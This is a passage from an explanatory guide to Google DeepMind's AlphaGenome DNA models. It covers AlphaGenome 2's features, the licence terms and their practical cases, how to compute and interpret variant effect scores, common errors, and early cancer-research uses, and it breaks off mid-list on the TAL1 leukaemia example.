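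Users of AlphaGenome 2 can choose a condition from Google DeepMind's list or define one with their own single-cell RNA measurements, which record how active each gene is in individual cells. The model accepts up to 256 human cells per call and infers the condition from them without retraining, which could spare many laboratories the work of fine-tuning. However, Google DeepMind warns that the model may miss what is distinctive about cells that differ greatly from those in its training data. Laboratories also still need to fine-tune the first model for a type of measurement that neither model predicts.

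Each call for a single prediction from AlphaGenome 2 covers only one condition, while the first model scores a variant in all its tissues and cell types at once. Comparing 2,000 variants across 50 cell types with AlphaGenome 2 therefore means 100,000 combinations of variant and cell type. The software can send them in batches, but the total is far above the few thousand predictions for which DeepMind recommends the API. It makes sense to use the first model or the Atlas to find promising variants and tissues, and then AlphaGenome 2 to compare the relevant cell types.

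DeepMind generally recommends AlphaGenome 2 for new analyses, but recommends the first model for some purposes, including reproducing the *Nature* results, scoring all tissues at once and predicting PRO-cap signals. Unlike AlphaGenome 2, the first model also provides a measure of how extreme a variant's score is compared with those of common variants.

Non-commercial researchers can use AlphaGenome 2 for free, but only through the API. Companies can use it only in a private preview. Gayoso and colleagues plan to release the code and weights after the paper is formally published, according to the PyTorchKR summary, which gives no date. The first model's published paper and open weights came seven months after its preprint. Until the second model's weights are released, researchers who define a condition with data from their own cells have to send that data to DeepMind.

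Gayoso and colleagues have used AlphaGenome 2 to score nearly 7 million variants, chosen because they are common or because earlier studies had linked them to a trait. That is less than 0.1% of the number the first model scored for the Atlas, and the set leaves out most of the rare variants that matter in rare disease.

### An example: 2,000 variants or a whole genome

A geneticist who has narrowed the search for the cause of a patient's disease to 2,000 variants can score them all through the API in 33 minutes, at one second each. Downloading the weights or booking time on a supercomputer would take longer than scoring them.

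A typical person's genome has 4 to 5 million variants, which is four to five times the API's suggested maximum. Scoring them one by one through the API would take 46 to 58 days. With the weights and eight H100s, the same job would take about a week.

The Atlas makes this unnecessary for the single-letter variants, which make up most of the total. The geneticist can download the AVI file and match it against the patient's variants on an ordinary computer. If those variants were a random sample of all possible changes, about 1% of them, or roughly 40,000, would have an AVI of 20 or more. The real number is probably lower, because most variants a person carries are common, and DeepMind trained the AVI model to treat common variants as neutral. Removing the common ones first would shorten the list further.

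A typical genome has roughly half a million insertions and deletions, known together as indels. DeepMind scored more than 100 million indels that other studies had observed in people, but the three download files described by Switzerland Omics cover only single-letter changes. A patient with a rare disease may also have an indel that nobody has seen before.

No database could list every possible indel. Each position allows only three single-letter changes but about 1.4 million insertions of up to ten letters, because each added letter can be any of four. Across the genome, that comes to thousands of trillions of possible insertions, before counting any deletions or longer insertions.

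The geneticist therefore has to run the model on any indel that isn't in the Atlas. An indel shifts all the DNA after it, so DeepMind's software lines up the two predictions before comparing them. Scoring all half a million indels would take nearly six days at one second each, which is under the API's maximum but well beyond its recommended use. Removing the common ones first could make the job small enough for the API. If 200 of the original 2,000 candidates were indels, the API could score them in less than four minutes.

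However, the results would not be directly comparable with the AVI scores of the other 1,800. AlphaGenome returns predicted effects on each track, while an AVI score also accounts for conservation and damage to the protein. The geneticist would have to rank the indels separately or compare both groups on one kind of effect, such as splicing.

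## What the terms of use permit and forbid

Universities, non-profit organisations, government bodies, journalists and private individuals may use AlphaGenome free of charge for non-commercial work. Companies need a paid licence, even for basic research. Neither free nor paid access covers clinical use. The rules on using predictions to train other AI models depend on whether the predictions came from the API, the Atlas or a downloaded copy of the weights.

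### The documents and what each one covers

Two documents set most of the rules. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome API Additional Terms of Service* (2025), dated 25 June 2025, came out with the API and adds to Google's general API terms. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025), dated 10 December 2025, covers the weights, which Google calls model parameters, and the predictions people make with them. In both documents, "output" means any prediction obtained from the model.

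| Document | What it governs |
|---|---|
| API terms, June 2025 | Use of the API and its output |
| AlphaGenome Terms of Service, as summarised in November 2026 | API output and Atlas scores |
| Model parameter terms, December 2025 | The weights, models derived from them, and their output |
| Output terms | What others may do with predictions that a researcher publishes or passes on |
| Apache 2.0 licence | The source code |

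The Apache licence is by far the most permissive. It lets anyone, including companies, use, change and sell the code, provided they keep the legal notices. The restrictions in the model parameter terms apply to the weights, the output and anything derived from them, but not to the code. A company can therefore take DeepMind's code and train its own model from scratch on measurements it has the right to use. It would need a lot of hardware. According to the model card on Hugging Face, DeepMind used 256 of Google's own AI chips for pre-training and 64 H100s for distillation.

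### Who may use the model

Google requires both the user's organisation and the work to be non-commercial. A biotechnology firm may not use AlphaGenome, even if one of its scientists only wants to score a single variant for a lecture. A university may use it, but not "in connection with any commercial activities", which include research on a company's behalf. The only exception is journalism, so a commercially owned newspaper may use the model for its reporting.

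The terms are slightly inconsistent about private individuals. The detailed restrictions in both documents allow them, but the summary at the top of the model parameter terms lists only organisations, and anyone who accepts those terms confirms that they do so on behalf of their organisation. An unaffiliated researcher is probably still entitled to use the weights. A doctoral student who clicks "Accept" also confirms that they have the authority to commit their university to the terms.

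API keys are personal, and colleagues may not share one, even within a laboratory. One member can still run predictions for everyone else, because the ban doesn't cover results. Google may ask API users to prove their name and organisation. It also bars people from the weights if they live in an embargoed country or if it has previously ended their access, including to the API, for breaking the rules.

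### Sharing and publishing predictions

Researchers may publish predictions and share them with other non-commercial users. Companies may receive them only "indirectly via a scientific publication, open source release or to support journalism". An academic can therefore publish a table of predicted splicing effects in a journal, but can't email it to a drug company beforehand.

Anyone who publishes or passes on output must attach a conspicuous notice that the output terms apply, and must describe any changes they made to the predictions. Google suggests including a copy of the output terms and a text file named "Legally Binding Terms of Use", with a statement that anyone who uses the information accepts the output terms.

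The notice requirement also covers material derived from output, which Google defines to include images, adaptations and even descriptions. Taken literally, this definition covers the results paragraph of almost any paper that uses the model. Google probably does not want a legal notice under every such paragraph, but a supplementary table of scores clearly needs one.

The June 2025 API terms allowed authors to add their own terms if they also included Google's use restrictions. The model parameter terms forbid any additional terms that conflict with the output terms. Many open-access journals publish under the Creative Commons Attribution licence (CC BY), which allows commercial reuse, so an author who puts AlphaGenome scores under that licence grants readers rights that Google withholds. Authors can avoid this by putting the scores in a separate file with Google's notice and stating in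 the article that its licence doesn't cover them.

Google doesn't claim to own the predictions, but it reserves the right to generate the same ones for other people. This will happen whenever two laboratories score the same variant.

### Clinical use

Both documents forbid using AlphaGenome for clinical purposes or relying on it for medical advice. They also forbid "making decisions in domains that affect material or individual rights or well-being", with healthcare as the example. Google Cloud's documentation also limits the paid commercial version to research and describes it as neither intended nor cleared for clinical diagnosis.

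The terms still allow medical research. A university team may run the model on variants from a hundred patients' tumours to learn how a cancer starts, but it may not use the predictions to choose treatment for any of those patients.

### Training other models

In June 2025 Google forbade API users to train models "for predicting the effects of genetic variants similar to AlphaGenome". This was a fairly narrow ban on imitations. A group that fed API predictions into a model of how patients respond to a drug, for example, had a good argument that its model was not similar. It was less clear whether the ban covered a model that sorts variants into harmful and harmless, since such a model also predicts the effects of variants but gives a different kind of answer.

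The model parameter terms take another approach. Their summary forbids using output to train machine learning models except where the terms expressly permit it, and the definition of a "derivative" then determines much of what they permit. Three kinds of model count as derivatives:

- modified versions of the weights, such as a fine-tuned model;
- works based on the weights;
- any other model that someone makes "to perform similarly to AlphaGenome" by transferring patterns from its weights or output.

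The third kind explicitly includes distillation, the teacher-and-student method that DeepMind used to train AlphaGenome. A distilled model is a derivative even if it has a different design and contains none of DeepMind's model weights. Non-commercial users may make and distribute derivatives, but the same terms apply to the new model. They also apply to its predictions, because Google's definition of output includes predictions from derivatives. If another academic trains a model to imitate those predictions, that model also falls under the terms.

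The definition covers models that imitate AlphaGenome, but nothing in the terms clearly permits training a model that does a different job. Read literally, the terms allow an academic to copy AlphaGenome but not to use its predictions to train a tumour classifier, which is very unlikely to be the intention. Under a simpler rule in the Hugging Face model card, any new model trained on AlphaGenome's predictions must be governed by the model parameter terms. This reading is more sensible, though a group planning a large project would be wise to confirm it with DeepMind.

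The ban has since widened for the API. Google DeepMind's documentation of November 2026 summarises the current terms as forbidding the use of direct API output and Atlas scores to train machine learning models, and it does not limit this to similar models. The drug-response project that was probably acceptable in 2025 would now break the rules if it used the API.

An academic can thus get essentially the same splicing prediction from the Atlas or from their own copy of the weights. Only the prediction from their own copy may go into a training set, and the resulting model must stay non-commercial.

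InstaDeep, another AI company that develops models of DNA, also restricts distillation. Its licence allows distilled models only if they are non-commercial and their makers release them under the same licence. Google's condition is a little looser, since it doesn't require makers to release their distilled models.

### Fees, termination and liability

The API is free, but under the June 2025 terms Google may start charging after at least one month's written notice. Users who don't want to pay would have to stop using the API immediately, even in the middle of a project. They could switch to the weights, whose terms don't provide for charges, but Google can withdraw the weights. Most changes to the weights' terms take effect 14 days after Google posts them, and users who disagree with a change have to stop using the weights, the output and any derivatives.

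Under the API terms, a user may have to delete all output and everything derived from it, and make others who received it do the same. This applies when Google terminates the user's access for any of three reasons: the user breached the terms, a law or court order requires it, or Google believes the user's conduct causes harm or liability. Scientific journals are exempt, so published articles can stay as they are. But a collaborator at another university who built an analysis on the predictions would lose those predictions, even if they had done nothing wrong.

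Under the model parameter terms, Google may end a user's rights at any time, even without a breach. The user must then delete the weights, the output and all derivatives, including fine-tuned models, so a group could lose a model it had spent months training on its own measurements. These terms don't require the user to recall copies from other people, but they also don't include the exemption for journals.

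Both documents limit Google's total liability to $500, even if Google was negligent. The model parameter terms also exclude lost profits and indirect losses. A user who breaks those terms or uses the model unlawfully has to cover Google's costs, with no upper limit, if a third party sues over it. Institutions that the law exempts from such promises, including some public bodies, are exempt here too. Disputes go to courts in Santa Clara County, California, with exceptions for government organisations and for countries whose laws don't allow this.

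### Case 1: a university group funded by a drug company

Neither document mentions funding. Permission depends on whether the group is working on the company's behalf, whether the work is connected with commercial activity, and whether the company gets the predictions or any rights in them. These details are usually in the funding contract.

A research group can very probably use AlphaGenome if a drug company donates money for its work on inherited heart disease, claims no rights and reads the results when they appear in a journal. If the company instead chooses the genes, receives monthly reports and has the first option to license any discovery, the arrangement breaks the terms, which forbid the group to do research on the company's behalf, share output with it directly or give it rights in that output.

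Many agreements fall in between. A company may pay a researcher's salary and ask only to see each manuscript 30 days before submission. If a manuscript contains AlphaGenome predictions, sending the company that preview shares them with it directly. The group could remove the predictions from the preview copy, but that would not solve the larger problem if the project as a whole is research for the company. In that case, the company should buy a licence through Google Cloud and run the predictions itself.

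### Case 2: a hospital laboratory diagnosing a patient

A non-profit or state hospital can use AlphaGenome for research, but its diagnostic laboratory can't use the model to decide whether a variant explains a patient's illness. The ban applies even if a doctor checks the result and the prediction is only one of several pieces of evidence.

Hospital research groups can still use predictions to work towards a diagnosis, by choosing which variants to study and then testing them experimentally. If an experiment shows that a variant disrupts a gene, the diagnostic laboratory can rely on that result. Researchers at the Broad Institute did roughly this with a variant in the gene DNM1 from a patient with severe epilepsy. The AVI score led them to the variant, laboratory tests confirmed the predicted effect, and the variant was then reclassified as likely to cause disease, as Kahn reported.

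Read literally, the terms forbid any use of the predictions in clinical diagnosis. According to Kahn, however, DeepMind's own paper describes the Atlas as a research tool that can form only part of the evidence behind a diagnosis, which gives predictions a small role. The difference will matter more if the European Bioinformatics Institute adds AVI scores to its Variant Effect Predictor as planned. Staff at diagnostic laboratories that use the program could then see a score beside a patient's variant and, under the terms, would have to disregard it.

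### Case 3: an academic who trains a smaller model on the predictions

An academic might want to train a small model that imitates AlphaGenome's splicing predictions and runs on a laptop. The easiest way to get training data would be to download the Atlas's splicing scores, but the current terms forbid using those scores or API output to train such a model. The June 2025 API terms would also have ruled out the project, because the small model would do the same job as AlphaGenome.

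The academic can instead download the weights and use them to generate the training data. The small model would be a derivative, so the academic could share it with other non-commercial researchers or post it publicly, with a copy of the model parameter terms and the required notice. The academic has to make sure that anyone who receives the model privately is a non-commercial organisation, but does not have to check each person who downloads a publicly posted copy.

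The academic couldn't release the small model under an ordinary open-source licence, because that would allow commercial use. A company the academic later founded couldn't use it without Google's permission either. Someone who hopes to commercialise a model would do better to train it on laboratory measurements from the start, without using AlphaGenome's predictions.

### Case 4: a start-up that reads a published table of scores

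If a university team publishes a table of AlphaGenome scores for 500 variants and a start-up developing a genetic test finds it, the team hasn't broken the terms, because publication is one of the ways they allow predictions to reach a company. But that exception protects the team and doesn't clearly give the start-up a right to use the table.

The start-up's employees can read the paper and may learn from it that one variant probably disrupts a certain gene. If they then investigate that gene with their own experiments, Google seems to have little basis for objecting. Copying all 500 scores into the company's software is much riskier, because under the notice attached to the table, use of the information is subject to the output terms, and Google makes output available only for non-commercial purposes.

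Whether such a notice binds a reader who never clicked "Accept" depends on contract law, and the answer may vary between countries. Copyright generally doesn't protect bare facts, but EU law gives separate protection to databases, so a whole table may be better protected than a single score. A start-up would be unwise to build a product that depends on the scores while its right to use them is uncertain.

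A company that downloads the three Atlas files that Switzerland Omics describes is using the Atlas directly and needs a commercial licence. Kohli told reporters that even Isomorphic Labs, DeepMind's sister company for drug discovery, would need one.

Paying customers get some freedoms that free users lack. Google normally lets customers use preview versions of its generative AI products only for testing and forbids them to show the output to third parties. Google Cloud's *Additional Terms for Generative AI Preview Products* exempt AlphaGenome 2 from both restrictions, so a company in the preview can use the model commercially and share its predictions with a partner.

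### Whether AlphaGenome is open source

DeepMind released AlphaGenome's code and weights in January 2026. The code is open source but the weights are not, although SiliconANGLE reported that DeepMind had "open-sourced" AlphaGenome. Under the most widely used definition of open source, maintained by the Open Source Initiative, a licence may not restrict what people use the software for. The definition's examples of forbidden restrictions are bans on business use and on genetic research. ScanCode LicenseDB, a public database of software licences, classifies the model parameter terms as "Non-Commercial" in its entry *AlphaGenome Model Terms of Use 2025*.

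The distinction matters in practice because the code without the weights is an untrained model. A company that reads "open source" and downloads both could break the terms by using the weights commercially. An accurate but clumsier description would be "open code, with weights free for non-commercial use."

The best argument for restricting the weights is financial. Google bears the cost of developing the model and running the free API, and drug companies can afford to pay. If licence fees keep the service free for universities, most academic users lose little. Free release also seems to have been contentious inside the company. The database for AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein-structure model, is free to use, and Scientific American's *New Google DeepMind atlas could transform our understanding of genetic diseases* mentions reports that this helped cause recent upheaval at DeepMind, including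 Demis Hassabis's move from its leadership to Alphabet, Google's parent company.

Patient safety is a weaker argument for the commercial restriction. It supports the ban on clinical use, because nobody has validated AlphaGenome for diagnosis. But a university hospital can misuse a prediction as easily as a company can, and Google sells companies the same model with the same warning. Google could let everyone use the weights for research and still forbid clinical use, although a licence with that condition wouldn't count as open source either.

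One argument against the restrictions is that geneticists combine many data sources in shared tools, which both companies and universities use. Kahn reports that Ewan Birney, whose institute hosts the Variant Effect Predictor, said such tools are most useful when open and connected to other sources of data. He was welcoming the Atlas, not criticising its licence, but his point applies to the licence too. According to Ensembl, the genome database that the predictor belongs to, scores from AlphaMissense, DeepMind's earlier model for protein changes, are available under CC BY. Anyone can put them into a commercial product or a training set if they credit the source. The AVI score is partly built from AlphaMissense but carries much tighter conditions.

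Critics can also point out that Google trained AlphaGenome on measurements that public research consortia had collected and shared. This makes the training ban look one-sided, because Google has restricted the kind of reuse it benefited from. Still, Google isn't obliged to give the model away, since the consortia made their data available for others to build on.

For academic science, Google's power to revoke access is a more serious problem than the fee. Other researchers need to repeat published analyses years later, and an ordinary open-source licence gives them a lasting right to do so. Google can withdraw AlphaGenome, change the terms at two weeks' notice or order a user to delete the data behind a paper. It may never do any of this to a researcher acting in good faith, but it could remove the problem and keep its commercial income by making the non-commercial licence permanent for those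 who follow the rules.

### The research exemption in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. The Next Web's *Google’s map of every possible DNA typo could speed up rare disease* (2026) argued that European law therefore treats the free and commercial versions of the Atlas differently. It also cited a January 2026 paper in *npj Digital Medicine*, which found the exemption hard to apply because researchers' goals change, their original intentions are difficult to prove, and academic and commercial work often overlap within one project.

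The exemption depends on whether research is the sole purpose, so it doesn't separate free from paid use as neatly as The Next Web suggests. A drug company that pays Google Cloud for AlphaGenome and uses it to look for new drug targets is doing scientific research and development in the ordinary sense, and Google's documentation limits it to research anyway. A university hospital that uses free predictions to diagnose patients is not doing research.

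The word "sole" causes more difficulty. Google offers the same model free to academics for research and sells it to companies. Google could argue that both groups use it only for research, which fits the restrictions on use. A regulator could reply that Google put the paid version into service to earn money, so research was not its only purpose.

Losing the exemption would not by itself impose heavy duties on Google or its users, because the Act places most of its obligations on systems it classes as high-risk, which include AI in many medical devices. A company that built AlphaGenome into a diagnostic test would be most affected, but Google's terms already forbid that use.

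A change of purpose is the more likely problem for a university. Suppose a hospital research group fine-tunes AlphaGenome to study a blood disorder, and two years later the hospital's doctors start using the results to diagnose patients. The exemption may well have applied at first, because the group built its model for research, but it would be hard to rely on once the model was in clinical use. The group would also have broken Google's terms, and Google could order it to delete the model.

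## How to run a prediction and read the scores

AlphaGenome's software can plot predictions for one tissue with and without a variant, or summarize the difference as a variant effect score for each track. Either takes a few lines of Python. Interpreting the results is harder, because a single variant can produce about 38,000 scores and the software accepts some wrong inputs without warning.

### Choosing the variant and the DNA around it

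Google DeepMind's *Quick start*, a tutorial for new users, tests a variant on chromosome 22 that changes the A at position 36,201,698 to a C. Geneticists already knew that this variant affects gene expression in the colon. The user defines it by entering the chromosome, the position, the reference letter and the new letter. Google DeepMind's *Batch variant scoring* shows how to score a list of variants, which the user enters in a tab-separated file with the same details and a name for each variant.

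The position must come from the reference genome version that AlphaGenome uses, which is hg38 for human DNA and mm10 for mouse DNA. The software counts variant positions from 1 but the boundaries of a DNA window from 0. Someone who copies a variant position from a file that counts from 0 will therefore test the letter before the intended one.

For deletions and insertions, the user also has to call the function `normalize_variant`. In a stretch such as AAAA, deleting any one of the As leaves the same sequence, so two files may list the same deletion at different positions. The function moves the deletion to the leftmost possible position.

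The user next chooses a window length of 16,384, 131,072, 524,288 or 1,048,576 letters. The software centres the window on the variant and includes the real sequence on either side. In the tutorial, the longest window runs from position 35,677,410 to 36,725,986 and contains 37 genes. Google DeepMind recommends the longest window for accuracy. Shorter windows run faster but may cut off the gene that the variant affects, and even the longest can't show an effect on a gene more than about 524,000 letters away.

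### Choosing tissues and tracks

Each tissue or cell type has a code from a standard biological vocabulary. The tutorial uses UBERON:0001157, the code for the transverse colon, to request RNA-seq tracks. One code can cover several tracks. For example, the code for the right lobe of the liver covers three RNA-seq tracks.

A tissue's name doesn't fully describe the sample. For example, the DNase-seq track for lung comes from embryonic tissue, according to the details that the software returns with each track. It may still be the best accessibility track available for a lung disease of old age, but the researcher should know that the tissue is embryonic.

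Researchers who don't know which tissue matters can start with `score_variant`, which returns one number per track for all tissues at once. They can then plot a few tissues using `predict_variant`, which returns the full predicted signals for the tissues they name. This is a reasonable way to explore, but for a study of a particular disease, it is safer to write down the relevant tissues before looking at any scores.

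### Comparing the two predictions

The tutorial plots the prediction for the reference DNA in grey and the one for the altered DNA in red, and zooms in on about 33,000 letters around the variant. With the C, the model predicts that the cell makes less RNA from the gene APOL4 and skips one of the gene's exons. In such a plot, lower expression reduces the signal across all of a gene's exons, whereas skipping an exon removes the signal from that exon only.

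The plot also includes a line for the opposite DNA strand, where the model predicts hardly any RNA. Each line has its own vertical scale, so small fluctuations on this one can look like a real effect. The tutorial tells users to check the scale and ignore this line.

These plots look like laboratory data, but they show predictions. JBrowse's *AlphaGenome predictions*, a guide to viewing the tracks in a genome browser, points out that every other track in the browser's documentation shows measured data. If someone has measured RNA in the same tissue, it makes sense to compare those measurements with the grey line first. If the prediction is badly wrong for the reference DNA, there is little reason to trust the predicted effect of a variant.

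### What the scores measure

Plots are practical for a handful of variants, but comparing hundreds requires a numerical score for each. The software calculates this score differently for each type of track. Google DeepMind's *How variant scoring works* gives the formulas for AlphaGenome 2. The first model's scoring functions have the same names and make the same kinds of comparison.

| Type of track | Where the software measures the signal | Score |
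|---|---|---|
| Gene expression (RNA-seq) | The gene's exons | ln(mean altered signal + 0.001) − ln(mean reference signal + 0.001) |
| Chromatin accessibility, transcription factor binding, start of copying (CAGE) | 501 letters around the variant | log₂[(total altered signal + 1) ÷ (total reference signal + 1)] |
| Histone marks | 2,001 letters around the variant | Same as for accessibility |
| Contacts between stretches of DNA | 1 million letters around the variant | Average size of the change in contacts that involve the variant's location |

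The expression and accessibility scores are both log ratios, so 0 means no change, a positive score means the variant increases the signal, and a negative score means the variant reduces it. They use different logarithms, so halving a gene's expression gives a score of about −0.69, while halving accessibility gives about −1. The small constants (0.001 and 1) keep the formulas from failing when a signal is zero.

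The accessibility score covers only about 250 letters on each side of the variant. If a variant in an enhancer also closes the chromatin at a gene 200,000 letters away, the score misses that change. The expression score can still show a resulting change in the gene's expression, because the software calculates it for every gene in the window.

An insertion or deletion makes the two sequences different lengths. To compare them, the software keeps the reference positions, uses the highest predicted signal among any inserted letters and assigns zero signal to deleted letters. DeepMind fixed a fault in this step on 14 July 2026, so older scores for insertions and deletions are worth recalculating.

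### How the splicing scores combine

A variant can disrupt splicing in several ways, and AlphaGenome has a separate score for each:

- **Splice sites:** the largest change, anywhere in the gene, in the probability that a letter is a splice site.
- **Splice site usage:** the largest change in the fraction of RNA copies that use a site.
- **Splice junctions:** the largest change, on a log scale, in how much RNA joins one particular site to another.

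Google DeepMind's *Scoring variants on their splicing effect* combines them as follows:

*combined score = highest splice site score + highest usage score + highest junction score ÷ 5*

Dividing the junction score by 5 keeps its larger values from dominating the total. A variant that scores 0.8 for splice sites, 0.6 for usage and 3.0 for junctions gets 0.8 + 0.6 + 0.6 = 2.0. According to DeepMind, most variants score between 0 and 6, and those above 1.0 generally have a large effect. DeepMind was still working on a recommended cut-off when it wrote the tutorial.

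The combined score has no direction. A score of 2.0 could mean that the cell skips an exon or that it includes a false one, and the researcher has to plot the junctions to find out which.

It also takes the highest value across all genes and tissues. In a suspected muscle disease, a high score might come from a splicing change in the testis or in a neighbouring gene. To avoid this, the researcher can select the relevant gene and tissue before applying the formula. With the first model, selecting a tissue works only for usage and junctions, because its splice site probabilities are the same for every tissue.

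### Quantile scores

A raw score of −0.1 is hard to judge on its own, so AlphaGenome also reports a quantile score, which ranks the raw score against the scores of a set of common variants on the same track. For scores that can be positive or negative, quantiles run from −1 to 1. A quantile of −0.97 means, roughly, that the predicted drop is more extreme than the predicted effects of 97% of those common variants.

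The APOL4 variant shows why a researcher needs both numbers. The accessibility scores below come from Google DeepMind's *Scoring and visualizing a single variant*, and the RNA score comes from the quick-start tutorial.

| Predicted signal | Tissue or cell type | Raw score | Quantile score | Approximate change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility | T cells | −0.102 | −0.966 | 7% less |
| Accessibility | CD4-positive T cells | −0.113 | −0.956 | 8% less |
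| Accessibility | B cells | 0.032 | 0.738 | 2% more |
| Accessibility | Motor neurons | −0.009 | −0.259 | 0.6% less |
| RNA from a pseudogene | Right renal pelvis (part of the kidney) | 0.008 | 0.994 | 0.8% more |

The most extreme quantile in the table is for a 0.8% change in the RNA of a pseudogene, a disabled copy of a gene. This change is unlikely to matter and is probably the least important effect in the table. Its quantile is high because most common variants have even less effect on a given gene. Because a high quantile only shows that an effect is unusual, readers also need the raw score to see how large it is.

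The two kinds of T cell also swap order between the two scales, because each track has its own background of common variants. Quantiles are therefore better for comparing different types of track, such as accessibility and expression. DeepMind recalibrated the quantiles on 18 June 2026, so repeating the example may give slightly different values, and a study should use scores from a single date.

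Neither scale has an official threshold for calling a variant harmful. *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth* (2026) quotes an AlphaGenome team member who told users on the community forum that there is no recommended cut-off and that the right method may differ between types of variant and track. The preprint also warns against comparing raw expression scores from different parts of the genome, because a score of 0.1 is ordinary near the start of a gene but extreme in a distant enhancer. The quantile score, as defined, does not correct for that distance.

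A researcher might rank candidate variants by quantile within the chosen tissues, discard those with a tiny raw score, and plot the rest. Averaging each variant's scores over hundreds of tracks is a poor shortcut because it hides an effect that occurs in only one tissue. The preprint uses the largest effect instead, as the developers advised.

### Finding the letters that matter

In silico mutagenesis (computer-simulated mutation) can help explain why a letter matters, which a variant effect score alone doesn't show. The software changes every letter of a short stretch of DNA to each of the three alternatives, one at a time, and scores every change. Positions where changes have a large effect probably belong to a motif that a transcription factor recognises.

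The quick-start tutorial does this for 256 letters on chromosome 20, which makes 768 variants. It scores each variant for its effect on accessibility within a 501-letter window, this time as a simple difference in the average signal. Every variant gets 305 scores, one for each DNase-seq track, but the tutorial keeps only the score for K562, a widely used leukaemia cell line.

The software then condenses the results to one value per position and draws the DNA sequence with each letter's height proportional to its value. The tallest letters are between about positions 225 and 240, so the model's prediction of open chromatin in K562 cells depends most on this stretch of about 15 letters, which is a plausible length for a motif. Other programs, such as Tomtom, can compare the stretch with known motifs to suggest which transcription factor binds there.

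The calculation is demanding, so the tutorial uses the shortest window, 16,384 letters. That is long enough to predict local accessibility but a poor choice for predicting the expression of a distant gene.

Some variants create a motif, as the leukaemia mutations near TAL1 do. Scanning the reference DNA won't reveal such a motif, so the researcher has to scan the altered sequence as well and compare the two. The method can also miss a motif when a nearby copy does the same job, because changing either one alone may have little effect.

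### Common errors

Choosing the wrong tissue can make a harmful variant look harmless. For example, the gene CYP2B6, which encodes an enzyme that helps break down drugs, is active mainly in the liver. In a tissue where the gene is switched off, the model should predict almost no RNA with or without the variant. So if both predicted lines are nearly flat, the tissue may be wrong, and the result doesn't show that the variant has no effect.

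The opposite mistake is to search all the tissues and report the best score. For the APOL4 variant, the RNA-seq results alone fill 14,652 rows, one for each combination of gene and track. By the definition of the quantile score, about 1% of the results for common variants lie beyond ±0.99, so an average common variant would have roughly 147 such rows in a table this size. Related tracks tend to have similar scores, so one variant may have far more of these rows and another none. If a variant linked to heart disease has its highest score in skin, that score is most likely a result of searching so many tracks.

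A large raw score can also come from a gene that is barely active. Suppose the average RNA signal across one gene's exons rises from 0.001 to 0.003, and the average for another gene rises from 1 to 2. Both changes score about 0.69, but 0.003 is still almost no RNA. DeepMind's software provides "active allele" scores to help identify such cases. For expression, this score is the higher of the gene's two averages, which is 0.003 for the first gene and 2 for the second.

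Active allele scores are also easy to misread, because they appear in the same table as the log ratios. One row for the APOL4 variant, for PRO-cap in K562 cells, has a raw score of 2,151. That is too large to be a log ratio, so it must be an amount of signal. A user who sorts the whole table by raw score will see such rows at the top and may mistake them for enormous effects.

Using the wrong genome version is harder to notice. C228T, a common cancer mutation in the region that controls the gene TERT, is at position 1,295,228 of chromosome 5 in the older version hg19, but at 1,295,113 in hg38. *Distance-Dependent Miscalibration of AlphaGenome Regulatory Effect Scores Against Experimental Ground Truth* reports that the API returned a score instead of an error message for the hg19 position, even though hg38 has a different letter there.

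This happens because the software writes the user's reference letter into the DNA without checking that it matches the genome. That is useful for comparing two letters that both differ from the reference. But if the position is wrong, even the "reference" prediction is for a sequence that doesn't exist in the reference genome.

A score near zero for a variant known to have a strong effect can mean that its position comes from the wrong genome version. Comparing every reference letter with hg38 before scoring is the reliable test. A wrong position will have the expected letter about a quarter of the time by chance, so a single variant can pass, but a list of 20 from the wrong version will almost certainly include mismatches. The free tool UCSC LiftOver converts positions between versions.

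Finally, no AlphaGenome score is a probability of disease. A quantile of 0.99, like an AVI score, is only a rank. About one common variant in a hundred has an effect at least that extreme on any given track, and nearly all common variants are harmless. The APOL4 variant reduces a gene's predicted expression and disrupts its splicing, but the tutorial doesn't connect it with any disease. According to the model card on Hugging Face, AlphaGenome predicts molecular effects, while disease also depends on wider processes such as development and the environment.

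### What changes with AlphaGenome 2

The first model processes the DNA once and uses the result to make predictions for all tissues. In AlphaGenome 2, the chosen cell type affects DNA processing from the earliest layers onward, as Gayoso and colleagues explain, so the model has to run separately for each cell type. DeepMind's software keeps the two models in separate modules, `v1` and `v2`, and a methods section should name the one used.

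AlphaGenome 2 also predicts signals that nobody has measured in the chosen cells. With the first model, a request for a missing combination, such as a certain histone mark in a certain tissue, produces no track. AlphaGenome 2 returns a prediction anyway, with one of three labels:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `observed` | The training data included this measurement in these cells |
| `imputed_supported` | Nobody measured this signal in these cells, but the model can infer it from another measurement there |
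| `imputed_exploratory` | DeepMind has not benchmarked predictions of this kind and advises treating them as hypotheses |

Researchers should check the label before ranking anything, because an exploratory prediction can have as high a score as one based on measurements.

The scoring formulas carry over, with additions for new types of data. For single-cell accessibility, the software measures the signal over 1,201 letters instead of 501. A new score for DNA methylation, a chemical mark on DNA, leaves out any methylation site that the variant creates or destroys. The combined splicing score keeps its formula, but splice site probabilities now depend on the cell type. Google DeepMind advises calculating this score only for cells with measured splicing or full-length RNA data.

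The biggest loss in AlphaGenome 2 is the quantile score, because the model reports only raw scores. A user who gets −0.1 for accessibility in one type of T cell has no built-in way to tell whether that is unusual. If the first model covers a similar cell type, its quantile gives a rough idea. A more direct check is to score a few hundred common variants in the same cell type with AlphaGenome 2, preferably at similar distances from their genes, and count how many have an effect at least as large.

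## What cancer researchers have done with it

Cancer researchers have used AlphaGenome to re-examine mutations whose effects they already knew and to rank long lists of inherited risk variants. None of the best-documented studies reports a new cancer-causing mutation that the model identified and an experiment confirmed. The clearest success is still DeepMind's own test on leukaemia mutations near the gene TAL1. The model missed the effects of other mutations near the same gene when an outside group tested it on them.

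### How a few extra letters switch on TAL1

T-cell acute lymphoblastic leukaemia (T-ALL) is a cancer of immature T cells, a type of immune cell. Its cells carry driver mutations, which help the cancer grow, and passenger mutations, which don't benefit them. About 60% of the known drivers involve non-coding changes, according to *Systematic profiling of AGO2-associated circRNAs and functional investigation*, so T-ALL suits a model of non-coding DNA.

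In healthy people, TAL1 helps immune cells mature and then shuts down, as The New York Times explained. In some leukaemias it stays on. When experimenters examined tumour samples from 146 children with T-ALL, they found that 8 had small changes, 2 to 18 letters long, at the same non-coding spot about 7,500 letters before the start of TAL1. These changes switch on the gene in several steps:

1. Extra letters complete a motif that the transcription factor MYB recognises, so MYB attaches to a place where it normally can't.
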